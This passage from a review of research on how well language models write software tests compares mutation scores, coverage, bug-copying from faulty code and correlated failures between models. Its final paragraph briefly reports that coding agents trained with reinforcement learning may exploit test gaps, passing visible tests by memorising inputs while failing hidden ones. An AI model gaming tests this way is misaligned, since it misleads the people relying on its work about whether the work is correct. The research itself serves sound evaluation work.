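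Sol's and Gemini's weaker suites each caught more than 200 mutants that neither of the other two models' suites caught. Adding both to Opus's suite raised the cost by about 24% and the number of mutants caught by about 8%. That may be worth paying for where a missed fault would be expensive. The extra suites also add invalid tests, and the mutation scores don't include the work of separating their failures from real ones.

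### Do agents build software they cannot verify?

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". Opus, for instance, wrote programs that passed 91.8% of the reference tests, but its test suites caught only 55.5% of the mutants. Because these percentages measure different things, we can't use the gap between them to measure how much better Opus is at coding than at testing.

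One good decision can make a program pass many tests. A coder who writes a loop over all the files a user names has handled two files or thirty, perhaps without thinking about either case. A test writer gets credit for the multiple-file case only by writing a test with more than one file. The coding score also counts many tests of ordinary behaviour that any working program would pass, while each mutant is a fault in one narrow behaviour.

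The way the mutants were selected lowers the testing score further. Only one test in the reference suite catches each of nearly three quarters of them. A suite that catches 55.5% of these mutants might catch far more of the faults that break several things at once. The score is useful for comparing models on the same mutants, but it doesn't estimate the share of ordinary bugs that a suite would catch. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that mutation scores can be informative about real bugs, at least when the tests were written for correct code (see the next section).

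The coding score may be too high for a related reason. If only one reference test catches a fault, there are probably similar faults that no test catches, and the agents' programs may contain some of them. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found this kind of problem in another benchmark graded by tests, where strengthening the tests showed that success rates had been inflated.

The main limitation is that the researchers did not run the suites on the agents' own programs. Opus's programs failed 8.2% of the reference tests, which would be about 56 failures for an application with 679 tests, so there were real bugs to find. Running Opus's suite on Opus's program would have shown how many of these bugs it caught. The results show that the models' suites miss many planted faults, but they don't show that the models can't find the faults in their own software.

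A suite with a modest mutation score can still show that a program is faulty, because one failing test is enough. Suppose a program has five faults, each as hard to catch as an average mutant, and a suite catches or misses each one independently. Opus's suite would then reject the program 98% of the time, and Luna's 66% of the time. The overlap results suggest that assuming independence makes these figures too high. A suite that rejects a program may still miss some of its faults, and those will remain after a developer fixes the ones it finds.

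Verification is in one respect harder than the mutation scores suggest. The researchers used the reference program to remove invalid tests before they counted any mutants, but a developer testing new software has no such program. The average reference suite has 944 tests, so Opus's suites probably have around 860, of which about 30 would fail even on a correct program. The developer would have to work out which failures come from real bugs.

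There is also some evidence that agents gain little from their own tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) varied the prompts of four coding agents so that they wrote more or fewer tests while fixing software issues, and found no significant difference in the final outcomes. The agents' tests may be too weak to guide their coding, or the agents may write good tests for things they have already got right. The result is also consistent with Sion and April's experiment, in which agents wrote correct services but their tests missed subtle faults.

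A more cautious conclusion is that current agents satisfy most of the requirements in a detailed specification but write tests that check many fewer of them. This is a weakness for anyone who relies on the tests alone.

### The ranking on other benchmarks

An older benchmark shows a similar ranking for a different reason. In *TestGenEval*, Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) asked ten models to write complete test suites for individual source files from 11 large Python projects. The models could read the code, and the files averaged more than 1,100 lines. The last column below is the mutation score divided by the share of suites with at least one passing test. It estimates the share of mutants those suites caught, assuming that suites with no passing test were scored as zero.

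| Model | Suites with at least one passing test | Mutation score | Estimated score of suites with a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 70B | 22.7% | 2.5% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.5% | 6.8% | 22% |
| Gemma 9B | 42.1% | 9.0% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.7% | 15.4% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.1% | 16.4% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 18.8% | 29% |

The largest Llama model caught more than twice as many mutants as the smallest, but nearly all of this difference disappears in the last column. The small model's main problem was writing a test that ran and passed. On TestSuiteBench, even Luna's tests were valid 74% of the time, so the differences between the 2026 models depend more on which behaviours their tests cover.

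Jain and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between models' scores on TestGenEval and on HumanEval, which measures coding ability with short programming problems. Gemma 9B wrote better tests than its coding score would suggest, and the CodeLlama models wrote worse ones. CodeLlama with 70 billion parameters did far worse on TestGenEval than Gemma with 9 billion, which is further evidence that a model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it writes tests.

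For short functions, a larger test writer may add almost nothing. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 500 candidate programs for each problem, and a method called CodeT chose among them using model-written tests. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion-parameter one changed the accuracy of the choice by only 0.5 percentage points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. The best accuracy that any method could have achieved from the test results changed by at most one point.

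They concluded that both models' tests left out behaviour needed to tell some incorrect programs from correct ones. Prasad and colleagues' results in the last section are consistent with this, since the larger Qwen2.5 model's inputs exposed more bugs than the smaller one's only when the models targeted the bug.

These findings don't contradict TestSuiteBench, because the tasks differ. A short function has few behaviours, and both models may test the same standard inputs. An application with 23 sections of requirements gives a stronger model more chances to cover something that a weaker one leaves out. CodeT also only needs to choose a good program from 500, so it can succeed with a suite that misses many faults. A company whose code is mostly small, separate functions would therefore have less reason to pay for a strong model to write tests than one that needs suites for whole applications.

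### Tests for real bugs

Tests ultimately need to catch the errors that programmers make, even if planted faults are a convenient substitute. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used 29 bugs from the history of open-source Python projects. It counted a bug as detected if a test failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one. Tests by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of the bugs (69%), while the projects' own human-written tests detected 5 (17%).

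Gemini had a large advantage in this comparison. Its prompt could include a description of the bug and the code change that repaired it, while the people had written their tests before the bug was known or without reference to it. The repair shows which behaviour was wrong and what it should have been, which helps in choosing both a test's input and its expected output. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as evidence about tests written during a bug fix to stop the bug from returning. SWE-Mutation, a 2026 benchmark drawn from 53 code repositories, also directs its test writers to a particular issue.

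The choice of bugs probably worked against the human tests as well. When a project's tests catch a bug while a programmer is still working on the code, the programmer usually fixes it before anyone records it, so the bugs in a project's history are mostly ones that its tests missed. A score of 5 out of 29 on such bugs doesn't mean that the tests catch only 17% of all errors.

One of the functions, from the video downloader youtube-dl, converts subtitle times into seconds. The human-written test used ordinary values such as "10", "3.5" and "7s", an empty string, and some letters. Gemini's test included ".5s", which the function failed to read because it required a digit before the decimal point. Someone who knows that the fault involves how the function reads numbers could easily think of this input. Many programmers would also try it without being told, but the human-written test did not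 include it.

The tests also differed in ways unrelated to who wrote them. Across all 52 tasks in the study, including 23 with no historical bug, Gemini's tests averaged 31 lines and five different inputs, while the human tests averaged 9.6 lines and three inputs. Both executed a similar share of the lines of code, 88.5% for Gemini's tests and 84.8% for the human tests.

The experiment used only one model, so it can't establish whether stronger coders also write better tests for real bugs. But it shows that comparing test writers can be misleading unless they have the same information. A small model that has read a bug report may write a more useful test than a much stronger model that has seen only the specification, because the report narrows down where to look.

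## Do coverage and mutation scores show which real errors will be caught?

The four palindrome tests from the first section, with the wrong one corrected, are f(120) = 121, f(123) = 131, f(45) = 55 and f(99) = 101. They execute every line of the correct program and catch all four mutants, so their coverage and mutation score are both 100%. But the program that compares only the first and last digits still passes them. It gives wrong answers only for numbers with four or more digits, and none of the mutants has a fault of that kind.

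A high mutation score is therefore reassuring only if the tests that catch mutants also tend to catch the errors that coders make. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) lists several ways to measure how closely a mutant resembles a real bug. One is the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that fail on each:

```
Ochiai = tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the bug)
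```

The coefficient is 1 if exactly the same tests fail on the mutant and the bug, and 0 if no test fails on both. Suppose the suite gains a fifth test, f(1200) = 1221, which is the only one that exposes the bug. The mutant that starts at n fails only f(99) = 101, so its coefficient is 0. The mutant that counts down fails four of the five tests, including the new one, so its coefficient is 1/√(4 × 1) = 0.5. Three of those four tests miss the bug, so a suite can easily catch this mutant and still miss the bug.

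### Comparing test writers on the same programs

Defenders of mutation scores reply that individual mutants don't have to resemble real bugs, as long as the suites that catch more mutants also catch more bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen tested this in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, using 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that includes the repaired version of each program. Eleven models wrote more than 100,000 tests for these methods. Two ran both with and without extended reasoning, making 13 test writers. A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired method and failed on the buggy one.

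The table gives the correlation between each test writer's average score and the share of bugs it detected, when the models wrote their tests from the repaired code. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Score | Suites of any size | 3 tests each | 5 tests each | 10 tests each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
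| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mutation score, all mutants | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mutation score, only mutants in code that the tests execute | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

Earlier studies of mostly human-written tests, by Inozemtseva and Holmes and by Papadakis and colleagues, found that such correlations mostly disappear when the suites are the same size. Here the correlations for the best two measures remained strong at every size. So if two models write tests for the same programs, the one with the higher branch coverage or mutation score probably catches more bugs. But with only 13 data points, the true correlation behind the 0.86 could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.96, by the usual approximation.

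Within a single model, the scores were much less useful. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 methods at random and compared the average score of the model's suites with the share of bugs those suites detected. The correlations with coverage were typically below 0.2, and those with mutation scores were also weak, so a model was hardly more likely to catch a method's bug when its suite for that method scored well. Whether a suite catches a particular bug depends largely on the bug. Over hundreds of methods, these differences between bugs mostly average out, so the scores can still separate better test writers from worse ones. A company could therefore use the scores to choose a test writer, but not to decide which of its functions have adequate tests.

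Mutants can also reveal gaps in a test suite even when they don't resemble real bugs. If a suite misses a mutant that breaks a requirement, it doesn't test that requirement adequately, and a developer can add a test that does. A low mutation score thus points to definite gaps, though a suite with a high score may still have others.

### When the program may already be wrong

The correlations above come from tests that the models wrote after reading correct code. That setup fits a developer who wants to protect a working program against future changes. But when a weak model checks a strong model's new program, the program may already contain the bug.

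When Zhao and colleagues gave the models the buggy methods instead, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was weak within and between models. Models that read buggy code often write tests that expect the buggy behaviour, for reasons the next section explains.

They did not compute mutation scores for the buggy methods, because mutation testing starts with tests that pass on the original program. If that program is buggy, this requirement excludes the tests that expose the bug. TestSuiteBench avoids the problem only because it has a reference program.

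### Hard faults in model-written code

The bugs in Defects4J are human mistakes, whereas Hamidi and colleagues studied faults in code written by five models: Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's small models GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini. For each task, each model wrote ten programs from the original description and ten from a version with a flaw such as a missing requirement. This produced 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks. A model then wrote extra tests to compare each program with the reference solution, and 73,785 programs behaved differently from the reference on at least one input.

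To separate easy faults from hard ones, the researchers gave each fault a difficulty:

```
difficulty = 1 − (tests that trigger the fault ÷ all tests)
```

A fault's difficulty ranges from 0, when every test triggers it, to 1, when no test does. The value depends on the tests as well as the fault. The fault in the palindrome program that compares only the first and last digits has a difficulty of 1 with random three-digit inputs, but 0.1 with random four-digit inputs.

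Most of the faults were easy to trigger. About 16% of them were triggered by more than 99% of the tests. The median difficulty was 0.66, and five tests drawn at random would trigger a fault of that difficulty about 87% of the time. Hamidi and colleagues dropped the 43,272 faults with a difficulty below 0.75, then kept only the hardest remaining fault for each task and coder, which left 6,066.

The researchers compared the criteria using another set of model-written tests, about ten per faulty program. They drew tests from this set in random order and kept each one that raised the suite's mutation score, stopping when the score equalled that of the full set. They did the same for branch coverage and statement coverage, 100 times per program. The table shows how many of the hard faults the resulting suites triggered, averaged over the five coders.

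| Benchmark | Faulty programs | Full set of tests | Chosen for mutation score | Chosen for branch coverage | Chosen for statement coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 520 | 32% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| MBPP | 1,530 | 38% | 27% | 50% | 34% |
| BigCodeBench | 3,925 | 62% | 47% | 44% | 40% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 91 | 53% | 39% | 44% | 42% |

No criterion was clearly best. Branch coverage has the highest overall average, 38.9% against 32.9% for statement coverage and 32.2% for mutation score, but this lead comes mainly from MBPP, where its figure looks wrong. Suites chosen by branch coverage are listed there as triggering 50% of faults and the full test set as triggering 38%, but a suite can't trigger more faults than the set it was drawn from. The two figures probably cover different programs, perhaps because some short functions have no branches. On BigCodeBench, which supplied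 almost two thirds of the faults, mutation score did slightly better than either kind of coverage. For the same number of tests, all three criteria were often little better than choosing tests at random.

In the BigCodeBench row, suites with the same mutation score as the full set triggered about a quarter fewer faults. The tests the researchers had discarded would have caught no additional mutants, but they would have triggered more of the coders' own errors.

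The suites triggered more faults than they detected. They detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults because their expected results were wrong or missing. When a model rewrote the expected results from the task description without seeing the code, the suites chosen for mutation score went from detecting 1.8% of the faults to 8.5%.

Mutants are known to resemble human bugs in which tests they fail, but Hamidi and colleagues suggest that they don't resemble language models' faults in this way. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. They didn't run the same experiment on human bugs, and they selected faults that were hard to trigger, which would lower any criterion's success rate. Half of the programs were also written from flawed task descriptions, so some "faults" may be reasonable guesses about a missing requirement.

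The results also don't show that better coders leave harder faults. On all four benchmarks, suites chosen for mutation score triggered more of GPT-5-Mini's faults than of any other coder's. On BigCodeBench, they triggered 77% of GPT-5-Mini's faults and 27% of those left by Llama 3.3, which is probably the weaker coder. However, the tests differed from program to program, and none of the five coders was among the strongest models of 2026.

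### Easy faults hide differences between test writers

If most of the faults in a pool are easy to catch, almost any suite catches most of them. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, a study of how models use the tests in their prompts. For 180 short Python tasks, they chose the three-test suites that caught the most and the fewest faulty programs in one pool, and a random suite. All the tests had correct expected outputs. They then ran the suites on a second pool of mutants, made with different kinds of changes.

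| Suite of three tests | Faulty programs caught in the second pool |
|---|---|
| Chosen for high detection | 92.3% |
| Random | 91.3% |
| Chosen for low detection | 62.0% |

The random suites did so well that even a perfect suite could have beaten them by only 8.7 percentage points. The carefully chosen suites scored 1.0 point higher than the random ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 3.5. The low-detection suites scored 30 points less than the high-detection ones, so the pool could be used to identify a very bad suite, but hardly to tell an ordinary suite from an excellent one.

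Liang and colleagues built the pool in a way that made this likely. They included a faulty program only if it failed at least one of the task's original example tests, so these basic tests already caught every program in the pool. Of the 1,236 programs in the second pool, 1,232 were mutants with a single change, and only four contained errors that a model had made by itself.

An invented example shows how the mix of faults affects a comparison. Suppose that a weaker tester catches 98% of easy faults and 10% of hard ones, and a stronger tester catches 99% and 60%:

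| Share of hard faults in the pool | Weaker tester | Stronger tester | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.2% | 95.1% | 5.9 points |
| 50% | 54.0% | 79.5% | 25.5 points |
| 90% | 18.8% | 63.9% | 45.1 points |

Based on results from the first pool, a company might reasonably decide that the weaker tester is good enough. But if the company's coder leaves mostly hard faults, as in the last row, the weaker tester would miss four out of five faults.

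*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on programming contest problems. Tests built with the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 caught nearly 100% of all wrong submissions to 100 problems, but just over 50% of a selected set. A random sample of 20 wrong submissions per problem gave almost the same inflated scores as the full collection, so a smaller pool isn't necessarily harder.

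To select their set, the researchers first dropped programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests. They then removed repetition by writing each program's results as a row of zeros and ones. Here are the four faulty palindrome programs on the five tests from the start of this section, with 1 for a failure:

| Faulty program | f(120) | f(123) | f(45) | f(99) | f(1200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
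| Counts down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the left half | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Starts at n | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compares only the first and last digits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row for the program that counts down is the sum of the rows for the program that copies the left half and the program that compares only the first and last digits. It adds no new pattern, so three programs are enough to represent all four. (In linear algebra terms, the table has rank 3.) When several sets of programs would work, the method looks for the set whose failures overlap least, which here leaves out the program that counts down.

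On the resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, the gap between models was wider when they had to write the expected outputs themselves. When a correct program supplied the outputs, tests from Qwen2.5-32B caught 51.6% of the wrong programs and tests from the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 caught 62.4%. When the models wrote the outputs, the figures were 15.4% and 33.7%. A harder pool of wrong programs can therefore show differences between models.

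It can also help to measure how often a test suite catches every wrong submission, because the average detection rate can be high even when most suites have gaps. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that shows a model correct and incorrect human solutions before it writes tests. The resulting suites caught 90.6% of wrong submissions, but they caught every wrong submission on only 32.6% of the problems.

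### What a pool of a strong coder's errors would need

TestSuiteBench's mutants separate the models well, but Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that the mutants need not reflect the distribution of real-world faults. TC-Bench's programs contain real mistakes, but people made them. Ma and colleagues found that language models' error patterns clustered tightly, while humans' were spread out. Tests built mainly from model-generated data also missed more human bugs than model bugs. A tester's score on human errors may therefore be well above or below its score on a model's errors.

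The pool would have to consist of finished programs that the strong coder wrote from ordinary task descriptions. If the coder normally tests and repairs its work, the pool should exclude errors it fixes along the way. Some errors do remain after testing. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and submitted them to the programming website LeetCode, whose tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

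That check also shows why a study should not rely on the test writers it is evaluating to identify the faulty programs for its pool. Hamidi and colleagues found their faults with model-written tests, so their pool left out any faulty program that those tests missed. If weak models can find only certain kinds of errors, a pool built from the errors they find overstates their ability. Extensive official tests, independent correct programs and later bug reports would each catch some of the errors that such tests miss.

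Planted faults can fill part of the gap. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), models wrote mutants to expose weaknesses in the basic tests of two Python benchmarks, and a much larger set of tests then separated the real faults from harmless changes. This produces hard-to-catch faults and takes fewer resources than waiting for a strong coder to fail. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) also cites evidence that model-written mutants often fail the same tests as real security flaws. But none of these studies shows that a strong coder would make such errors in the same places.

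A coder that attempts the same task ten times may make the same mistake each time. To estimate how many bugs a tester would catch in practice, the pool should keep these repeats in their natural proportions, whereas TC-Bench deliberately removes them. The pool should also include the coder's correct programs, so that researchers can measure false alarms.

Such a pool becomes harder to collect as coders improve. About 32% of the programs in Hamidi and colleagues' experiment were faulty, but with a coder that fails 2% of the time, researchers would need about 25,000 programs to collect 500 faulty ones. Even with 500 faulty programs, a measured detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or more if many of the errors were repeats.

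## Do test writers and coders fail in the same places?

A tester can miss a coder's bug by making the same mistake independently, perhaps because both models learned from similar material. It can also read the faulty code and copy the mistake. Using a different model as the tester might reduce shared mistakes, while hiding the code prevents copying. Researchers have measured copying directly, but most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from comparing coders with other coders.

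### How often models' programs fail together

Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. The models ranged from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2, but did not include the largest commercial ones. Each model made five attempts at each combination of language and prompt style, for a total of 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, and ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases per problem.

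Two poor programs will fail some of the same tests by chance, so the researchers needed a baseline. Suppose that program A fails F_A of T tests and program B fails F_B. If the failures are independent and all tests are equally hard, B's failures are like F_B tests drawn at random. The number that A also fails then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

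```
expected overlap E = F_A · F_B / T
variance V = F_A · F_B · (T − F_A) · (T − F_B) / (T² · (T − 1))
Z = (observed overlap − E) / √V
```

A Z near 0 means that the programs share about as many failures as chance predicts, and a positive Z means that they share more. Here are four invented pairs of programs, each run on ten tests:

| A fails | B fails | Both fail | Expected by chance | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
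| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Across all pairs of programs, Z averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. On an average problem, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures on ordinary tests than chance predicts. Part of the rise on edge cases comes from having more tests, because Z can't exceed √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. That maximum is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the 21 edge cases. Dividing each average by its maximum gives a correlation of about 0.68 for ordinary tests and 0.77 for edge cases.

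Pairs of programs by the same model were more alike than pairs by different models, with Z 0.36 higher on ordinary tests and 0.78 higher on edge cases. The prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution, so telling a model to think differently is unlikely to make it an independent tester.

These correlations don't show that similar training causes the shared failures. Some tests are harder than others, and Eckhardt and Lee proved that this alone makes independently written programs fail together. Nogueira and colleagues analysed edge cases separately to reduce this problem, but difficulty also varies within each group of tests. They did not measure how often human programmers fail together on the same tests, which would help separate the effect of training from that of difficulty.

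### Why a low correlation may not help a weak tester

Stronger models' failures were less correlated with those of other models. The pair with the lowest average Z (0.80) was GPT-OSS, which got 80% of its retained programs fully right, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which got 45% right. The pair with the highest (2.40) was Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, both weak models.

This seems encouraging for a weak tester paired with a strong coder, but Z can be low even when the tester is wrong on every input where the coder is. Suppose that in the last row of the table above, program A is the strong coder's program and program B is the weak tester's attempt to work out the right answers. B fails the only test that A fails, yet Z is just 0.8 because B also fails five other tests, which makes the overlap less surprising.

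Z doesn't measure how often the weaker model fails when the stronger one does, which is what matters for testing. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that the correlations are low because strong models avoid simple errors that weaker models share. On some problems, for example, many programs were too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. This explanation is also compatible with a weak tester missing most of a strong coder's bugs.

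### From two coders to a tester and a coder

Correlated failures between coders matter most when the tester solves the task to get its expected outputs, because it is then acting as a second coder. Voting among several programs gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, the average program had an 88% chance of passing every test, and a majority vote of five raised this to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given, and the share was 24% when the same model wrote all five programs.

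A tester doesn't always need to be able to solve the task. A model that can write only a slow program can still test another program's speed by giving it a large input and timing it. So two models that make the same coding error may differ as testers, depending on which checks they try. The reverse also happens. In Sion and April's experiment, agents handled subtle cases correctly in their code but didn't test them.

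Ma and colleagues come closer to comparing a tester with a coder. They had three models write 50 tests per problem and found that the models' own programs did much better on these tests than on the official tests of AtCoder, a programming contest website. Shared mistakes could explain this gap, but so could tests that are weak in general. The models' test suites often caught fewer than 60% of incorrect human programs, so they were poor at finding human bugs too.

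The finding that tests built from model-generated data miss human bugs more often than model bugs is evidence against the simplest version of the shared-mistake argument. If models mainly missed their own kind of error, we would expect these tests to miss model bugs more often. But the human and model bugs may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who made them.

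### Tests that copy the bug

The evidence on copying is stronger, because researchers can show a model the code or hide it while keeping everything else the same. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared tests that eleven models wrote from correct and incorrect code. On 41 examples from real projects, tests written from correct code detected 13.5% of the bugs, compared with 7.1% for tests written from incorrect code.

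In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked models for a program and then for tests in the same conversation, as many people do with a coding assistant. They used the same five models as Hamidi and colleagues, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. Each model wrote ten programs per task. They discarded programs that were correct, crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, then chose the remaining program that failed the fewest.

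In one condition, the model saw this faulty program in the conversation, presented as its own answer, and then wrote tests. In the other, it began a new session and saw only the task description. Tests written with the faulty code in view detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-Mini.

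In a separate comparison using new sessions throughout, adding the faulty code to the task description lowered detection by 13 points on average. Removing the description then lowered it by only another 2 points, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code once they could see it. Prompts asking them to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check their own tests each still left detection at least 13 points below what the models achieved from the description alone.

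Test suites written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though their inputs often triggered the fewest. Reading the code apparently helped the models choose inputs that triggered the fault, but the models then wrote the wrong expected outputs, as in the palindrome test f(123) = 121.

But copying explains only part of the poor results. Out of 100 faults, tests written after the code missed 86 and tests written without it missed 75, so hiding the code reduced the number missed by 11. The other 75 may reflect shared mistakes, badly chosen inputs or unrelated errors in the expected outputs, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The researchers had also selected faults that were hard to detect.

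Huang and colleagues reported that models were less likely to be misled by their own code than by other code. A company that lets a weak model read a strong model's program therefore can't count on using a different model to keep the program's mistakes from being copied into the tests.

### Replacing the code with a description

Test writers often have only the code and no good task description. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) looked for a way to test such code without copying its bugs into the tests. They used 318 Java methods from Defects4J and 13 test writers, as in their work on coverage and mutation scores.

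They call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy method and fails on the repaired one, and effective if it does the opposite. One method compares two pieces of text, but its buggy version wrongly reports a difference when the same text is stored as different data types. A model that read the buggy version wrote a misguided test that required the method to return "false" for two copies of "abc" stored as different types.

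Huang and colleagues had used a broader measure that counts a test as misguided if it passes on the buggy code. Zhao and colleagues found that 94% of such tests also pass on the repaired code, so most of them merely fail to trigger the bug.

In their remedy, a model first reads the code and writes a docstring, a short description of what the method is supposed to do. It then writes tests from the docstring without seeing the code. In a more advanced version, the model first looks for logical errors and missing checks and then describes how a corrected method would behave. The table gives averages for each test writer, each of which wrote a few thousand tests.

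| What the test writer saw | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Methods with at least one effective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| Buggy code and docstring | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| Neither | 64 | 95 | 55 |
| Docstring only | 113 | 187 | 73 |
| Advanced docstring only | 87 | 230 | 87 |

In every row, the test writer also saw the method's name, its parameters and the surrounding class. With only that information, the models exposed bugs in 55 methods, compared with 45 when they could also read the code. When given the repaired code, they wrote 304 effective tests and 16 misguided ones, but a developer who had the repaired code wouldn't need to find the bug.

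Replacing the code with the basic docstring increased the number of effective tests by 79%, and the advanced docstring more than doubled it. Adding a docstring without removing the code helped much less. This may explain why summarising the code didn't help in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, where the models could still see the code while writing the tests.

A docstring can repeat the bug too. Two people checked the 318 advanced docstrings written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that 48 preserved the bug and 198 described the correct behaviour. Gemini's tests caught the bug in 6 of those 48 methods and in 80 of the 198. The tests missed 60% of the bugs even when the docstring was correct, presumably because they didn't try the right input or didn't check the relevant result.

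The method only slightly raised the share of tests that wrongly failed on correct code, from 37.5% to 39.0%. It may work less well on private or specialised software. Defects4J uses well-known open-source projects, so a model may already know what the code should do. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that models may lack this knowledge about other software.

A company that pays for a stronger tester may gain little if it shows that tester buggy code. The models that wrote the most effective tests from repaired code also tended to be misled most often by buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two counts. This is partly because some models write more tests of every kind, but the correlation between the percentages was still 0.72. Reasoning models averaged 340 effective tests from repaired code, compared with 263 for other models. From buggy code, they averaged 97, compared with 113.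 With the advanced docstring, the reasoning models were ahead again, by 249 to 209.

### A new session or a different model

Sion and April propose keeping the tester separate from the agent that builds the software. The tester starts in a new session without the builder's conversation or tests, and may also be a different model. It writes its first tests from the specification alone. It reads the code and adds more tests only after the first ones are final. The builder never sees the tests, only the inputs on which its program fails.

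The paper reports results as well as a study design. Sion and April registered their two main hypotheses before running the experiment, which used the 46 planted faults and three services described earlier. They did not test other parts of the proposal, such as having a person approve a list of required evidence before any code is written.

The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote tests that detected 85.1% of the faults on average over five runs, and tests by the same model in a new session detected 95.4%. The difference comes from only 12 of the 46 faults. The new session did better on 11 of them and worse on one.

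GPT-5.5, the tester in another condition, also detected 85.1%. This result doesn't rule out a benefit from changing the model, because the comparison involves a single pair of models, which may differ in ability as well as in their blind spots. GPT-5.5 also used little more than half as many tokens as Sonnet in the same role.

The experiment also can't show whether separation prevents copying, because all the builder's programs were correct and the researchers planted the faults in other copies. In this setting, reading the code helped the tester, raising the share of faults it detected from 90.6% with the specification alone to 93.7% with both. This fits Zhao and colleagues' results, in which correct code improved the tests and buggy code made them worse. A tester doesn't know whether the code it has been given is correct, so it makes sense to write some tests before reading it.

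The new session's tests raised more false alarms than the builder's own. They rejected a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after the researchers corrected for a defect in their test-running software, while the builder's tests never rejected one.

### The bugs that survive a weak suite

Even if a tester and a coder start with unrelated weaknesses, using the tests to select programs will make the remaining bugs match the tester's weaknesses. The tests filter out programs with bugs they can detect, so the only bugs left are ones they miss.

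In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the three basic tests removed about two thirds of the faulty programs, but 32% of the programs that passed still had a fault. Running the same tests again would not catch those faults.

A new suite by the same tester may do slightly better, but it will probably have similar weaknesses. Suppose 70% of a coder's programs are correct, 20% have an easy bug and 10% have a hard one. Each new suite catches 90% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones, and never rejects a correct program. After each round, the coder learns to write the three kinds of program in the same proportions as among the programs that passed.

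| | Correct | Easy bug | Hard bug | Share of faulty programs a new suite catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 63% |
| After one round | 86.4% | 2.5% | 11.1% | 25% |
| After two rounds | 89.4% | 0.3% | 10.3% | 12% |
| After five rounds | 92.2% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 10% |

The programs improve in every round, so selection with a weak suite is still worthwhile. But the same tester's detection rate falls from 63% to 10%. The share of programs with hard bugs even rises in the first round, because such programs replace some of those the suite removed. Someone who relied on the original detection rate would greatly overestimate how much another round of testing would help.

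This example assumes that the coder only imitates the programs that passed. A coder trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, may also learn to exploit gaps in the tests. Sion and April cite research in which coding agents passed all the tests they could see but failed hidden ones, sometimes because they had memorised test inputs. Their own builder passed every hidden test.

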